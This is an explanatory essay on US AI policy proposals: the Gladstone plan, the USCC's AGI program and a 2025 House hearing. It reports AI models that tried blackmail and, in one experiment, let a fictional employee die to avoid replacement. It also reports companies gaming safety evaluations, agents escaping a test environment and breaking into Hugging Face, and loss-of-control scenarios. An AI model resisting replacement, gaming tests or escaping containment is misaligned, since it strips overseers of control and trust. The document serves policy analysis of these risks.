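The executive branch would begin with interim safeguards lasting one to three years. An AI Observatory would monitor the most advanced work, and an interagency task force would enforce safety and security rules on developers. The government would also tighten export controls on the chips and equipment that AI depends on. TIME reported that export licenses might depend on technology inside the chips that could reveal whether a buyer was using them for a large training run. Gladstone proposed relying on existing statutes for legal authority, such as the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct private industry, but acknowledged that these might not apply. In that case, the government would ask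 companies to comply voluntarily, which Mowshowitz doubted would work.

Preparedness is the least controversial part of the plan. Officials would receive training in how AI works, agencies would write contingency plans for particular scenarios, and analysts would list warning signs, as intelligence agencies do for a surprise attack. The regulator would later use the contingency plans to set its rules. For example, if planners decided they needed eighteen months' notice before a rival could match the best American model, the regulator would base its limits on computing power on that figure.

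The government would also pay for safety research, including alignment methods that would still work on AGI. Some of this research could be public, some would need access to the companies' private models, and some would be classified. Gladstone warned regulators against relying on evaluations, the tests that companies run to find dangerous abilities. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (2024), Gladstone reasoned that a developer who knows the questions in advance can adjust a model to pass, and that it is easier to teach a model to hide a dangerous behavior than to remove it. Gladstone added that a test can show that a dangerous ability is present but can't prove it is absent. Amodei had built his proposal to Congress around such tests.

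Starting in the fourth year, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to write rules and issue licenses. Developers would have a legal duty to prevent harm from their systems, including harm done by others who misuse them, and the worst violations would be crimes. In an emergency, officials could suspend a license, order a company to stop, or impose a general moratorium. A company could later sue for its losses if the order proved unjustified. The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026 would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a narrower version of these emergency powers.

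The plan's most contested measure concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Gladstone urged the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of weights for powerful models, possibly with jail terms. It also discussed limits on publishing research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that these might hurt the US industry and prove unworkable.

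Finally, the United States would extend the same rules to other countries through a treaty. An International AI Agency would check that countries complied, cloud computing companies would report large training runs, and a separate arrangement with allies would control the supply of chips.

### The example thresholds

The Gladstone plan describes a licensing system with four tiers, based on the number of operations (single additions or multiplications of two numbers) used to train a model. Mowshowitz gives the figures from the full report.

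| Tier | Operations used in training | Treatment in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ | Developers may train and publish freely |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Developers must check the model's score on a test of general knowledge |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Developers must keep the weights secure and may not publish them |
| 4 | Above 10²⁵ | Nobody may train the model for now, because of the risk of losing control |

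A model could also qualify for Tier 3 by scoring 70 percent on the knowledge test, which would cover a small model that was unexpectedly capable.

Mowshowitz used an outside estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, about twice the Tier 4 line. Google's Gemini Ultra was also above the line, Inflection-2 was barely above it, and he presumed that Anthropic's Claude 3 was above it too. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell a little below the middle of Tier 3. On these figures, the plan would have treated the best products on sale in March 2024 as too dangerous to build. TIME reported instead that the line might sit just above GPT-4 and Gemini, which would allow existing models but ban the next generation. The two readings differ by about a factor of two, and OpenAI had never published the true number for GPT-4.

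OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training computation of their current flagship models either, but all of these models very probably used at least half as much as GPT-4, which would put them in Tier 4. The European Union's AI Act also sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, as the law firm Fenwick notes. Models above it are presumed to pose a "systemic risk," which brings extra duties but not a ban. Biden's executive order required companies only to report models above 10²⁶ operations.

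Fixed computation thresholds also go out of date. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, developers at the end of 2026, nearly four years after GPT-4 came out, could match it with roughly a sixtieth of the computation, or about 3.5 × 10²³ operations. A model that the plan's example would have banned in 2024 would then fall in the middle of Tier 2. The test score would still catch it, so the computation threshold would not be enough by itself.

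The plan tied the tiers to a "breakout timeline". In nuclear policy, the term means the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. For AI, it means the time someone starting from scratch would need to train a model equal to the best in existence. In the plan's example, the target was eighteen months to match GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions.

To guarantee an eighteen-month delay, the government would have to keep track of quite small clusters, which helps explain why the plan focuses so heavily on chips. Eighteen months is about 47 million seconds, so a rival training a GPT-4 equivalent in that time would need to perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, was rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and might deliver a third of that in a long training run. The rival would therefore need about 1,300 H100s, and Meta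 alone was planning to own 350,000. After one year of threefold efficiency gains, the rival would need only about 450.

The Gladstone team replied to Mowshowitz that all the numbers were there to illustrate how to calculate consistent thresholds, and that the regulator should choose its own figures because any fixed ones would soon be obsolete. Mowshowitz, who had read the document closely and still taken the figures as proposals, accepted the correction but predicted that other people would treat them as proposals too.

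### What the interviews can show

The plan's interviews with 200 people can establish what some insiders feared but not how dangerous the technology is, and its largest claims have little empirical support. The executive summary opens by asserting that AI is creating new categories of risk comparable to weapons of mass destruction. Harris and colleagues cite four sources for this: an earlier study of their own, a tweet about malware, Amodei's testimony to the Senate, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The paper proves that for most goals, an ideal decision-maker in a simplified world does best by keeping its options open. This theorem makes the argument about shutdown precise, but it concerns agents that choose perfectly and leaves open whether training produces anything like them.

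According to Krietzberg's (2024) article for TheStreet, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, Gladstone acknowledged in its full report that there was no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. Gladstone relied on theory guided by experiments with weaker systems, an approach it said had "significant limitations." It also conceded that AI companies might have reasons to exaggerate how close AGI was, and that early regulation could do harm if progress proved slower than expected.

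Some of these qualifications got lost when people cited the plan. *The Problem*, a later essay arguing that governments must halt AI development, cites Gladstone's warning of an "extinction-level threat" and describes it as coming from a report that the State Department commissioned. The description is accurate, but a reader could easily mistake the warning for a government finding.

The number that attracted the most attention came from a poll of researchers at the leading companies, who privately estimated the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent, according to both Egan and Krietzberg. Edouard Harris later said that the team had asked only 5 to 10 people. He called the 20 percent answer "slightly more anomalous," but said that those working on the most advanced systems had consistently given higher numbers.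 The report described the estimates as informal and probably biased.

No such incident happened in 2024, which is weak evidence against the estimates. If someone started the year thinking it equally likely that the risk was 20 percent or zero, they should still give the 20 percent estimate a probability of 44 percent after an uneventful year (0.8 divided by 1.8). If the higher estimate had been 4 percent, its probability would be 49 percent, barely below the starting 50 percent.

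The question was also ambiguous. In the thread that Mowshowitz quotes, Edouard Harris gave the wording as the chance that "we end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. A researcher who expected decisions made in 2024 to cause a disaster in 2030 could have answered 20 percent, and nothing since would prove them wrong. Mowshowitz pointed out that "global and irreversible effects" might cover an AI campaign that changed the result of an election. If a catastrophe meant a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage, he would have put the risk for 2024 near the bottom of the range.

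In 2022 the research group AI Impacts ran a larger survey, asking machine learning researchers how likely human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was. According to Fortune (2026), the typical respondent put the chance at 5 percent, or 10 percent when the question specified a loss of control. These estimates were for the long run, not a single year. They are still opinions, but they don't depend on which few people Gladstone knew.

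The interviewees' stories are easier to check against later events. One interviewee said their company lacked the containment measures to stop an AGI from escaping, although the company thought AGI might be near. Another person, described in the report as having direct knowledge of a company's practices, judged that the company was gaming its safety evaluations. Mowshowitz mentioned a third account, of a company that tested newly enhanced autonomous agents with no monitoring. He considered these stories plausible, but objected that a skeptic could assume they came from the three most worried people out of 200. He wanted to know what share of interviewees thought their company was unprepared, a figure the report does not give.

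Two years later the worry about containment looked well founded. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, and that month more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI research. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models. None of this confirms that the risk of catastrophe in 2024 was 4 or 20 percent. But Jeremie Harris had told TIME that many of his sources kept quiet because they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly, and the 2026 letter suggests that they were less isolated than their anonymous quotations could show.

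### Objections and the authors' replies

Many critics rejected the plan's premise. Krietzberg noted that the plan depended on a technology that did not exist, and quoted researchers who considered extinction a distraction from present harms such as bias. Gladstone answered that the government could deal with both. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" in the report and that AGI was a long way off, but he approved of its measures to protect the supply chain and thought the five lines of effort were good ways forward. He doubted that the government could control AI even with new laws. Bader's response shows that someone could support much of the plan without believing its account of loss of control, and the plan made this easier by pairing loss of control with weapons.

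Gregory Allen, who had testified to the Homeland Security subcommittee the previous September, was the most direct critic of the plan's feasibility. He told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training runs above a certain size without some kind of external shock. Existing policy used compute thresholds to decide which companies had to report, not which models they could build. Mowshowitz answered that a year or two earlier Allen would probably have called a reporting rule unlikely too. Jeremie Harris did not claim that the proposals would be popular, but he argued that the industry had an interest in them, since a catastrophe could shut down AI research for everyone.

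Readers of Mowshowitz's essay objected that regulators rarely tighten a threshold once they have set it, so one meant to last for years has to start so low that it looks absurd. They also argued that if the law limits computation, researchers will work harder to get the same results with less of it, making the limit a worse guide to danger. Under the Gladstone plan, the agency could raise the threshold as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models showed dangerous abilities. That answers part of the objection, provided the agency is willing to ban products that people already use.

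The proposed ban on publishing weights would have hurt academics and small companies most, because they can study and adapt a published model but can't afford to train one. Edouard Harris called open source "overall massively positive for the world" and said the team had spent a lot of time looking for ways to avoid the recommendation. They were persuaded because a user with the weights can cheaply strip out a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at the open-model company Stability AI, criticized the thresholds early on. He still argued for open models in *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source* (2025), warning that keeping the best models behind paywalls could create "a new form of digital feudalism."

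The authors' reply is stronger for weaponization than for loss of control. Terrorists can use a published model for whatever help it can offer. But publishing a model makes loss of control more likely only if the model is capable enough to escape anyone's control, and no model published by 2024 was. Mowshowitz, who generally favors restrictions, saw no great harm in publishing even GPT-3.5, a Tier 3 model.

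Allen also asked whether a ban would simply move the open-source community to Europe. Mowshowitz expected that if Congress adopted the example thresholds as written, they would gravely harm American competitiveness and push AI development abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. He proposed setting the ban no lower than 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the Gladstone figure, and expected little damage at that level.

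Gladstone had answered that its rules would not touch most American AI companies, that some loss of speed was necessary to avoid leaving the public to bear the risk, and that better security would help the United States by stopping rivals from stealing its models. The last point is the most persuasive, although it supports the security rules and not the ban on training. Gladstone also acknowledged that heavy regulation could strengthen foreign chipmakers and so weaken America's hold on the supply chain.

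The plan relied on the treaty to address work moving abroad, and this is its weakest part. Mowshowitz found no discussion of what China would want in return for signing, or of how the system would work if China refused. Allen had told senators that China turned down every Pentagon request to discuss military AI, so refusal was a real possibility. The plan would also restrict China's access to chips, which makes it harder to get China to agree to limits on AI. Gladstone returned to the rivalry in 2025 with a paper on a government project to build superintelligence.

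## The case that the greater danger is China getting there first

Gladstone's plan to restrain the companies building AGI compared AI with nuclear weapons to argue for licenses, inspections and a treaty. Almost nine months after Gladstone finished it, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed paying those companies to build AGI sooner. In its 2024 report, published on 19 November, the Commission called for the United States to run a program like the Manhattan Project, the crash effort that built the first atomic bombs.

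Congressional leaders of both parties appoint the Commission's twelve members, whose legal task is to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. That task covers a Chinese lead in AI but not an American system escaping its makers, which helps explain why the Commission has paid so little attention to that possibility. In *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, its summary of a later report, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg called the Commission's stance on China "generally hardline."

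### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, which makes it hard for a contractor to plan a data center around a government order. The Commission therefore wanted the executive branch to have the money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies.

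The Pentagon would also give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest in its Defense Priorities and Allocations System. A supplier has to fill DX orders before ordinary military orders, and those before commercial ones. A maker of electrical transformers, for example, might have to supply the program's data center before a hospital. The system rests on the Defense Production Act, which Gladstone had hoped to use to restrain AI developers and the Commission wanted to use to give them priority.

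The recommendation includes no budget, deadline or lead agency, and "acquiring" could mean that the government would own the finished system or only that it would buy access. It also attaches no safety conditions to the money. A federal program whose stated purpose is to win a race would add to the competitive pressure that Gladstone had warned about.

The Commission made 32 recommendations and singled out ten as the most important. It did not formally rank the ten, but it put the one on AGI first in a list that does not follow the order of the report's chapters, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, called it the top recommendation. The other nine include ending normal trade relations with China, abolishing the duty exemption for small parcels, and assessing whether US intelligence would notice China preparing for war. MeriTalk counted six of the 32 as focused on emerging technology,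 and of those only the AGI recommendation was about building AI. All twelve members voted for the report, though their votes do not show how strongly each felt about any one recommendation.

The Commission asked for nothing on AI safety in its 32 recommendations. The ten key recommendations mention AGI only in the first, and never mention "loss of control" or "superintelligence". They use "control" only for exports and Chinese ownership, and "safety" only in the eighth, which would let the Consumer Product Safety Commission recall dangerous Chinese goods on its own authority. Outside those ten, the Commission asked for an inquiry into the safety certificates of Chinese consumer products and medical devices.

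### What the Commission knew about China

The proposal comes from the USCC's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which starts from the premise that some technologies give an advantage to whoever gets them first. The Commission wrote that a country with a lead in such technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor" and reap the economic benefits far into the century.

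The Commission also argued that China wants such a lead and has a record of organizing national efforts to gain one. Mao's government tested an atomic bomb in 1964 after a national effort called Project 596. State research programs founded in 1986 and 1997 helped pay for Tianhe-1A, once the world's fastest computer. In 2015 Beijing set targets for Chinese-made products in ten industries, including a domestic market share of 80 percent for electric vehicles and batteries and 40 percent for mobile phone chips. The Commission cited a claim in the *South China Morning Post* that China had met or exceeded 86 percent of the targets by April 2024.

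This is good evidence that the Chinese state can pour resources into an industry it has chosen, but weaker evidence that China could be first to a technology nobody has built. China tested its first atomic bomb nineteen years after the United States did, and other countries invented the electric car and the lithium battery. The Commission itself noted that China was short of highly skilled workers and had trouble turning its research and patents into groundbreaking innovations.

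The USCC's findings on AI were less alarming than its recommendation. It judged the two countries "neck-and-neck" across critical and emerging technologies but wrote that China was having "mixed success" in AI. The United States and like-minded countries had better chips, and the United States led in computing power, cloud services and AI models. Each country had some advantages in data. The Commission worried about the speed of Chinese progress and about military uses such as unmanned vehicles and "cognitive warfare," the attempt to shape how an enemy thinks. It also saw a gap in the export controls, because Chinese companies could rent time on advanced chips outside China.

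This argument applies even if China is behind. If AGI would settle the balance of power, a country that leads should extend its lead while it can. The argument is strongest if AI systems come to do much of AI research, since a small lead could then quickly become a large one. But people would then also have the least time to check each system before it helped build the next.

The USCC had little confidence in an agreement with Beijing, the alternative that Bengio and Gladstone favored. The two governments had agreed in late 2023 to limited cooperation on several subjects, including AI. A year later the USCC concluded that China had kept working against American policies without changing its own behavior.

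### The commissioners' defense

When the report came out, Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." He said countries that were first to exploit periods of rapid technological change had often shifted the global balance of power.

In February 2025, Axios asked two other commissioners whether they thought the fear of humans losing control of AGI was real and how they had taken it into account. Michael Kuiken, who had worked in Congress for two decades, replied that most people would rather the US government had the capability. "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week," he said. He added that there were definitely risks along the way and the country would have to confront them.

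Axios had asked about an AI that nobody controls, but Kuiken answered by choosing between two governments that each control their own. The laboratory's nationality would matter much less if nobody controlled the AI, though it would still matter somewhat. Kuiken could have made the stronger argument that, if someone is going to build AGI anyway, American officials can inspect a laboratory in California and perhaps order it to stop, but can do neither in Hangzhou. Federal contracts could increase that leverage, because the government can write conditions into a contract without waiting for Congress to pass a licensing law. But the Commission had not proposed any such conditions.

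Kuiken explained the kind of program he had in mind by pointing out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings had both relied on contracts with industry. He said the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. But the companies that worked on the bomb ran government-owned plants and made a product they could not sell to anyone else. Today's AI companies own their models and sell access to millions of customers, so a government that paid for AGI might not control what happened to it.

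Axios also asked whether a race called for more regulation. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, said the new Trump administration wanted to unleash the companies but was not "completely allergic to regulations." He said he would be more concerned if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

Kuiken said the AGI program had been his idea. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them if China was further ahead than they thought. In January 2025, two months after the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and Kuiken's warning looked prescient. But DeepSeek is a private company, and its success did not show that the Chinese state was running a program to build AGI.

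### The dispute over the evidence

The journalist Garrison Lovely had objected on the day of publication that the Commission offered no evidence for Helberg's statement. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages urging the United States to race for it. He pointed to China's 2017 national AI plan, which aimed for world leadership by 2030 but set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry's size. He calculated that this was less than a quarter of one forecast of the world market in 2030, which suggested ordinary industrial ambition. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

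Lovely also listed technical mistakes, including several references to "ChatGPT-3," a product that never existed. These are embarrassing in a report that recommends a national AI program, but they don't show that the Commission is wrong about China. The 2017 plan is also weak evidence of China's current intentions, because it predates ChatGPT by five years and Chinese leaders may have changed their minds. When a reader made both points, Lovely conceded that the plan was not the best guide to China's intentions, but replied that the Commission's failure to find evidence was itself fairly convincing evidence.

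That depends on how good the Commission is at finding information, and its members think it is very good. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview about the 2025 report, Kuiken recalled marking five or ten passages in his first staff draft to ask "Where on earth did you get this?" The staff had found the information in open sources, which amazed Kuiken, who had spent years reading some of the world's most sophisticated intelligence. Another commissioner, Leland Miller, said staff members often told commissioners that the evidence would not support a claim. If Lovely read the report correctly, the same staff documented China's chips, cloud services and batteries in detail but published nothing about a Chinese AGI program.

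The description of China's "general AI" policy that Luong later wrote for the Commission is also closer to Lovely's account than to a race for AGI.

Still, a government can hide a program, and Kuiken's argument does not depend on having found one. It rests on which mistake would do more harm. Suppose the chance that China is racing is *p*. Let *L* be the harm to the United States from holding back if China is racing, and *C* the harm from racing if China is not. Racing is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*). If losing a race would do nine times as much harm as running an unnecessary one, the chance that China is racing has to be above 10 percent, and if the two mistakes are equally bad, it has to be above 50 percent.

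Kuiken's rule therefore works well if an unnecessary race wastes only money. It is much harder to defend if racing makes a loss of control more likely or provokes China into a race it had not planned, as critics of the proposal argued. The historical precedents are mixed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before American intelligence expected, so anyone who had waited for proof would have been too late. But later evidence showed that the alarm over the missile gap was false.

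### 2025: an agency for economic pressure and a quantum goal

The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) contains 28 proposals. The first would create a single "economic statecraft entity" to take over export controls and sanctions from several departments. It would include the Commerce Department's export control bureau, the Treasury's sanctions office, a Pentagon technology office, and an office in the State Department bureau that commissioned the Gladstone plan. Its head would report to one cabinet member or directly to the president, and its staff would work inside the intelligence community.

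Miller and Kuiken both described a government that could not enforce its existing export restrictions. Miller told ChinaTalk that the official in charge of export controls works for the commerce secretary, whose main job is to promote American business abroad, so tough controls conflict with that job. Kuiken complained that decisions stalled at middle levels and never reached senior officials.

The Commission also proposed barring companies from selling Chinese customers AI chips above a certain level of performance, while still letting them rent those customers computing time over the internet. Cloud providers would have to verify who their customers were and report suspicious activity. Renting has an advantage over selling because a provider can cut off a customer but cannot easily take back a chip that has reached China. Gladstone had wanted cloud companies to report large training runs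 for a similar reason, but its rules would also have covered American developers.

The Commission's most ambitious technology goal for 2025 was "Quantum First" by 2030. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers, and a powerful enough one could break much of the encryption that protects banking and government secrets. The Commission wanted the United States to be the first to gain a practical advantage from them in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. For this recommendation, it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build code-breaking machines and is probably concealing its most advanced work, but it did not claim to have proof that China was trying to get there first.

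Kuiken makes the same argument about AGI, but here it is part of the recommendation itself. It is also easier to accept here, because the Commission could point to a specific harm and a wrong guess would do less harm. Part of the money would go to new encryption that quantum computers are not expected to break, which would be useful whether or not China was racing. A race to AGI would have no such benefit if it produced a system that nobody can control.

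The 2025 recommendations on export controls, biotechnology, chips, quantum computing and manufacturing include no AGI program and do not use the terms "loss of control," "safety," "AGI" or "superintelligence." The Commission may not have rejected the idea, since it chooses new subjects every year. But it brought back quantum technology, which had also been among its 32 recommendations in 2024, outside the top ten, with a date attached, and it did not bring back AGI in these proposals. One other recommendation, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified, so the public cannot know whether it includes some version of the program.

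### 2026: Chinese models, chips and data

By November 2026 Schriver was chair of the Commission and Kuiken was vice chair. Both had defended the AGI program to Axios, but the report they released moved further from it. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has one chapter on how China collects and uses data and another on its "bid to control the AI stack," the layers of technology from silicon wafers to finished models.

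According to Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language news report *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the Commission made 30 recommendations, ten of them key. (A year earlier, the Commission had asked Congress to restore the broadcaster's funding.) The AI proposals the article describes concern Chinese technology and American supplies, and do not include an AGI program.

The Commission's main AI worry in the account is US use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which quickly became popular. According to Reuters' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* (2026), the Commission warned in March that models from Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, helped by their low cost, dominated usage rankings on sites such as Hugging Face, and that this gave China a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage" despite its limited access to advanced chips.

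In November the Commission proposed independent security assessments and time-limited authorizations for such models in designated uses, including critical infrastructure, national security and work with sensitive personal data. It also wanted companies to disclose more about where their models came from.

These are versions of the controls that Bengio and Gladstone had wanted for the most powerful models from any country. A power company would need an independent assessment before relying on a Chinese model, but Radio Free Asia's description includes no such requirement for American models. The dangers it lists are to data and cybersecurity. The proposal came four months after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

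The Commission wanted to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to make companies selling advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity American customers needed. The requirement would cover capacity for advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins them. It would still allow some sales, whereas the 2025 rental scheme would have ended most of them.

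The Commission's other large proposal was an "American Data Initiative" to coordinate federal data management and treat data as an asset. Data brokers would need a person's consent to sell that person's information, and they could not transfer sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary, even with consent.

In August, Kuiken had called a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Shanghai news site's hostile retelling of a Reuters story. In a report that month, the Commission argued that American AI companies had largely exhausted the open internet as training data for language models, while China was systematically gathering data that nobody can scrape from websites, such as records from factories and working machines. China's many industrial robots could give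 it an advantage in software for commercial and military robots. Chinese companies had begun listing their private datasets on exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing.

This worry is more concrete than the one in 2024, and the Commission offered more evidence for it. It also concerns a different kind of lead, since a country can put AI into its factories and weapons faster than its rivals without building AGI. An American program to build AGI first would do little to prevent that.

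In July 2026 Kuiken led the Commission's first delegation to China in seven years. He later complained that it had received a cool welcome and had failed to get many of the meetings it wanted. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted by 观察者网, said Beijing regards the Commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder, and sees little to gain from letting technology executives speak candidly to its members. The commissioners had urged Congress not to wait for intelligence about China's plans, and they had little chance of learning about those plans from the people making them.

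## The case for winning the race and keeping control

The commissioners who defended the AGI program saw loss of control as a risk to deal with along the way. Others who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China gave it more weight. They argued that the country had to build the most powerful AI first and be able to control it, and many thought each aim would help the other.

### The House hearing of June 2025

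On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard testimony on AI. John Moolenaar, its Republican chairman, opened by placing AI at the center of a new Cold War. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, then played a clip from the film *The Matrix*. According to the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he said the clip showed "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control." He called that army a form of AGI, defined the term in one sentence and then turned to China, which he said was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI."

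An AI that spies on Americans for Beijing does what its owners want, unlike the machines in the film, which take orders from nobody. Krishnamoorthi warned that AGI would "surveil and suppress us at every turn," without making clear whether China or the AGI would be in charge. His remedies separated the two dangers more clearly. He and Moolenaar were introducing a bill that day to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. He was also working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to follow human values and the law, and he said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe.

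Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee that winning the race was "necessary, but not sufficient." He expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. He described an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 a job at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail him. Clark said every major company's models behaved similarly in such tests, but that nobody had yet seen this in real use.

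Clark concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." The experiment supports only part of that, because the model that attempted blackmail was Anthropic's own. When Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried, Clark said no, because American companies study such behavior and publish what they find, while nobody would know if a Chinese model behaved the same way. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." Clark's reassurance holds only as long as the companies choose to publish.

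Mark Beall, who co-wrote Gladstone's 2024 plan, had since moved to an advocacy group, the AI Policy Network. He told members of Congress that the United States was in two races. The first was with China for commercial and military advantage, and he wanted America to win it through export controls, deregulation and faster adoption. The second was the race toward superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time." For this he proposed a classified program to test models for loss of control and weaponization, and a "narrow dialogue with China" if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. This is a clear way to hold both warnings at once, but both races involve the same companies, chips and models, so a company that speeds up to win one also gets further in the other.

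Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, said the United States could lose the competition with China by carelessly letting China take its innovations or by slowing down out of fear. The closest he came to discussing loss of control was a warning that Chinese commanders might trust an algorithm's battle plan and start a war they couldn't win.

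Fourteen members asked questions, and four of them, including Dunn, asked about AI acting against the people who run it. Krishnamoorthi got Clark to confirm that in another experiment a model had let a fictional employee die to avoid being replaced. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether any country's failure, including America's, could produce an independent AI the whole world would have to deal with. She ran out of time and asked for written answers. Her question links the two warnings most strongly, because it gives Americans a reason to care about the safety of China's AI as well as its progress.

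Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said AI would soon do its own research and solve problems in ways people sometimes couldn't control. He then asked how the United States could "best harness" automated AI research while keeping it from China. Clark answered that nobody would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its successor. Moran also asked what line China must not cross. Beall said it was an AGI able to build its own successors, a line that would apply equally to an American laboratory. Moran agreed that it was a critical red line and added, "We have to win this race." Thirteen months later he co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

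### A standoff enforced by sabotage

At the same hearing, Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, called for the country to pursue AI dominance with "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project." Three months earlier, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had argued that such a project would provoke attacks that would stop it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

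*Superintelligence Strategy* describes three ways to lose control. Competition could push companies and armies to hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody could switch it off without wrecking the economy or the country's defenses. One person could release a capable agent without safeguards and tell it to survive and spread. Or developers could let AI systems conduct AI research on their own, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion." In its example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a person, which equals the raw labor of a million people. Even if that made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The paper calls losing control of a full-speed recursion "highly likely and the default" with existing safeguards.

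Hendrycks and colleagues also explain why a government might go ahead despite the risk of losing control. If officials think losing to a rival is as bad as extinction, they may accept a double-digit chance of losing control. Hendrycks and colleagues write that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10 percent risk is about 33,000 times higher.

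They object to the Commission's proposal because of how China would react. They picture a compound in the desert, visible to satellites, where many of the leading researchers are Chinese nationals. The Commission specified none of this, and it asked for AGI, not superintelligence. But the objection would apply wherever the project was built, because China would not wait for the United States to dominate it or lose control of the system.

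They use that to develop a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on the nuclear standoff. If a US project to reach superintelligence succeeds, China may be at America's mercy, and if the Americans lose control, China suffers along with everyone else. Beijing therefore has a reason to stop the project without having to decide which outcome is more likely.

Beijing also has the means to stop an American project. Spies can learn about it from engineers' phones and office messages. Hackers or well-placed insiders can then corrupt the data or the model, and because training is unpredictable, the engineers may blame an ordinary bug. If that doesn't work, attackers can go after the cooling systems and power plants, then fire missiles at the data center, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Washington could bury the data center, but construction would take three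 to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still betray it. Washington foresees this and doesn't start, and Beijing holds back for the same reason. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this already describes the situation of the two powers, and they deny advocating attacks.

They don't expect the standoff to stay stable on its own. They want governments to tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, to put large data centers far from cities and to agree not to fortify them. Inspections would help a rival tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs chatbots. Eventually, after a period of economic growth and better relations, several countries could jointly supervise a slow recursion and negotiate how to share the benefits.

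*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which the United States and China each hold back from a bid for AI dominance because the other would sabotage it. This appeals to people worried about loss of control because neither government has to trust the other or agree on how likely the danger is. But it also means that fear of Chinese sabotage, more than American law, would stop an American company from starting a recursion, in which AI systems improve themselves with little human involvement. For domestic policy, the paper favors clearer liability and mandatory tests of safeguards against weapons misuse, and it questions whether licensing could keep up with the technology.

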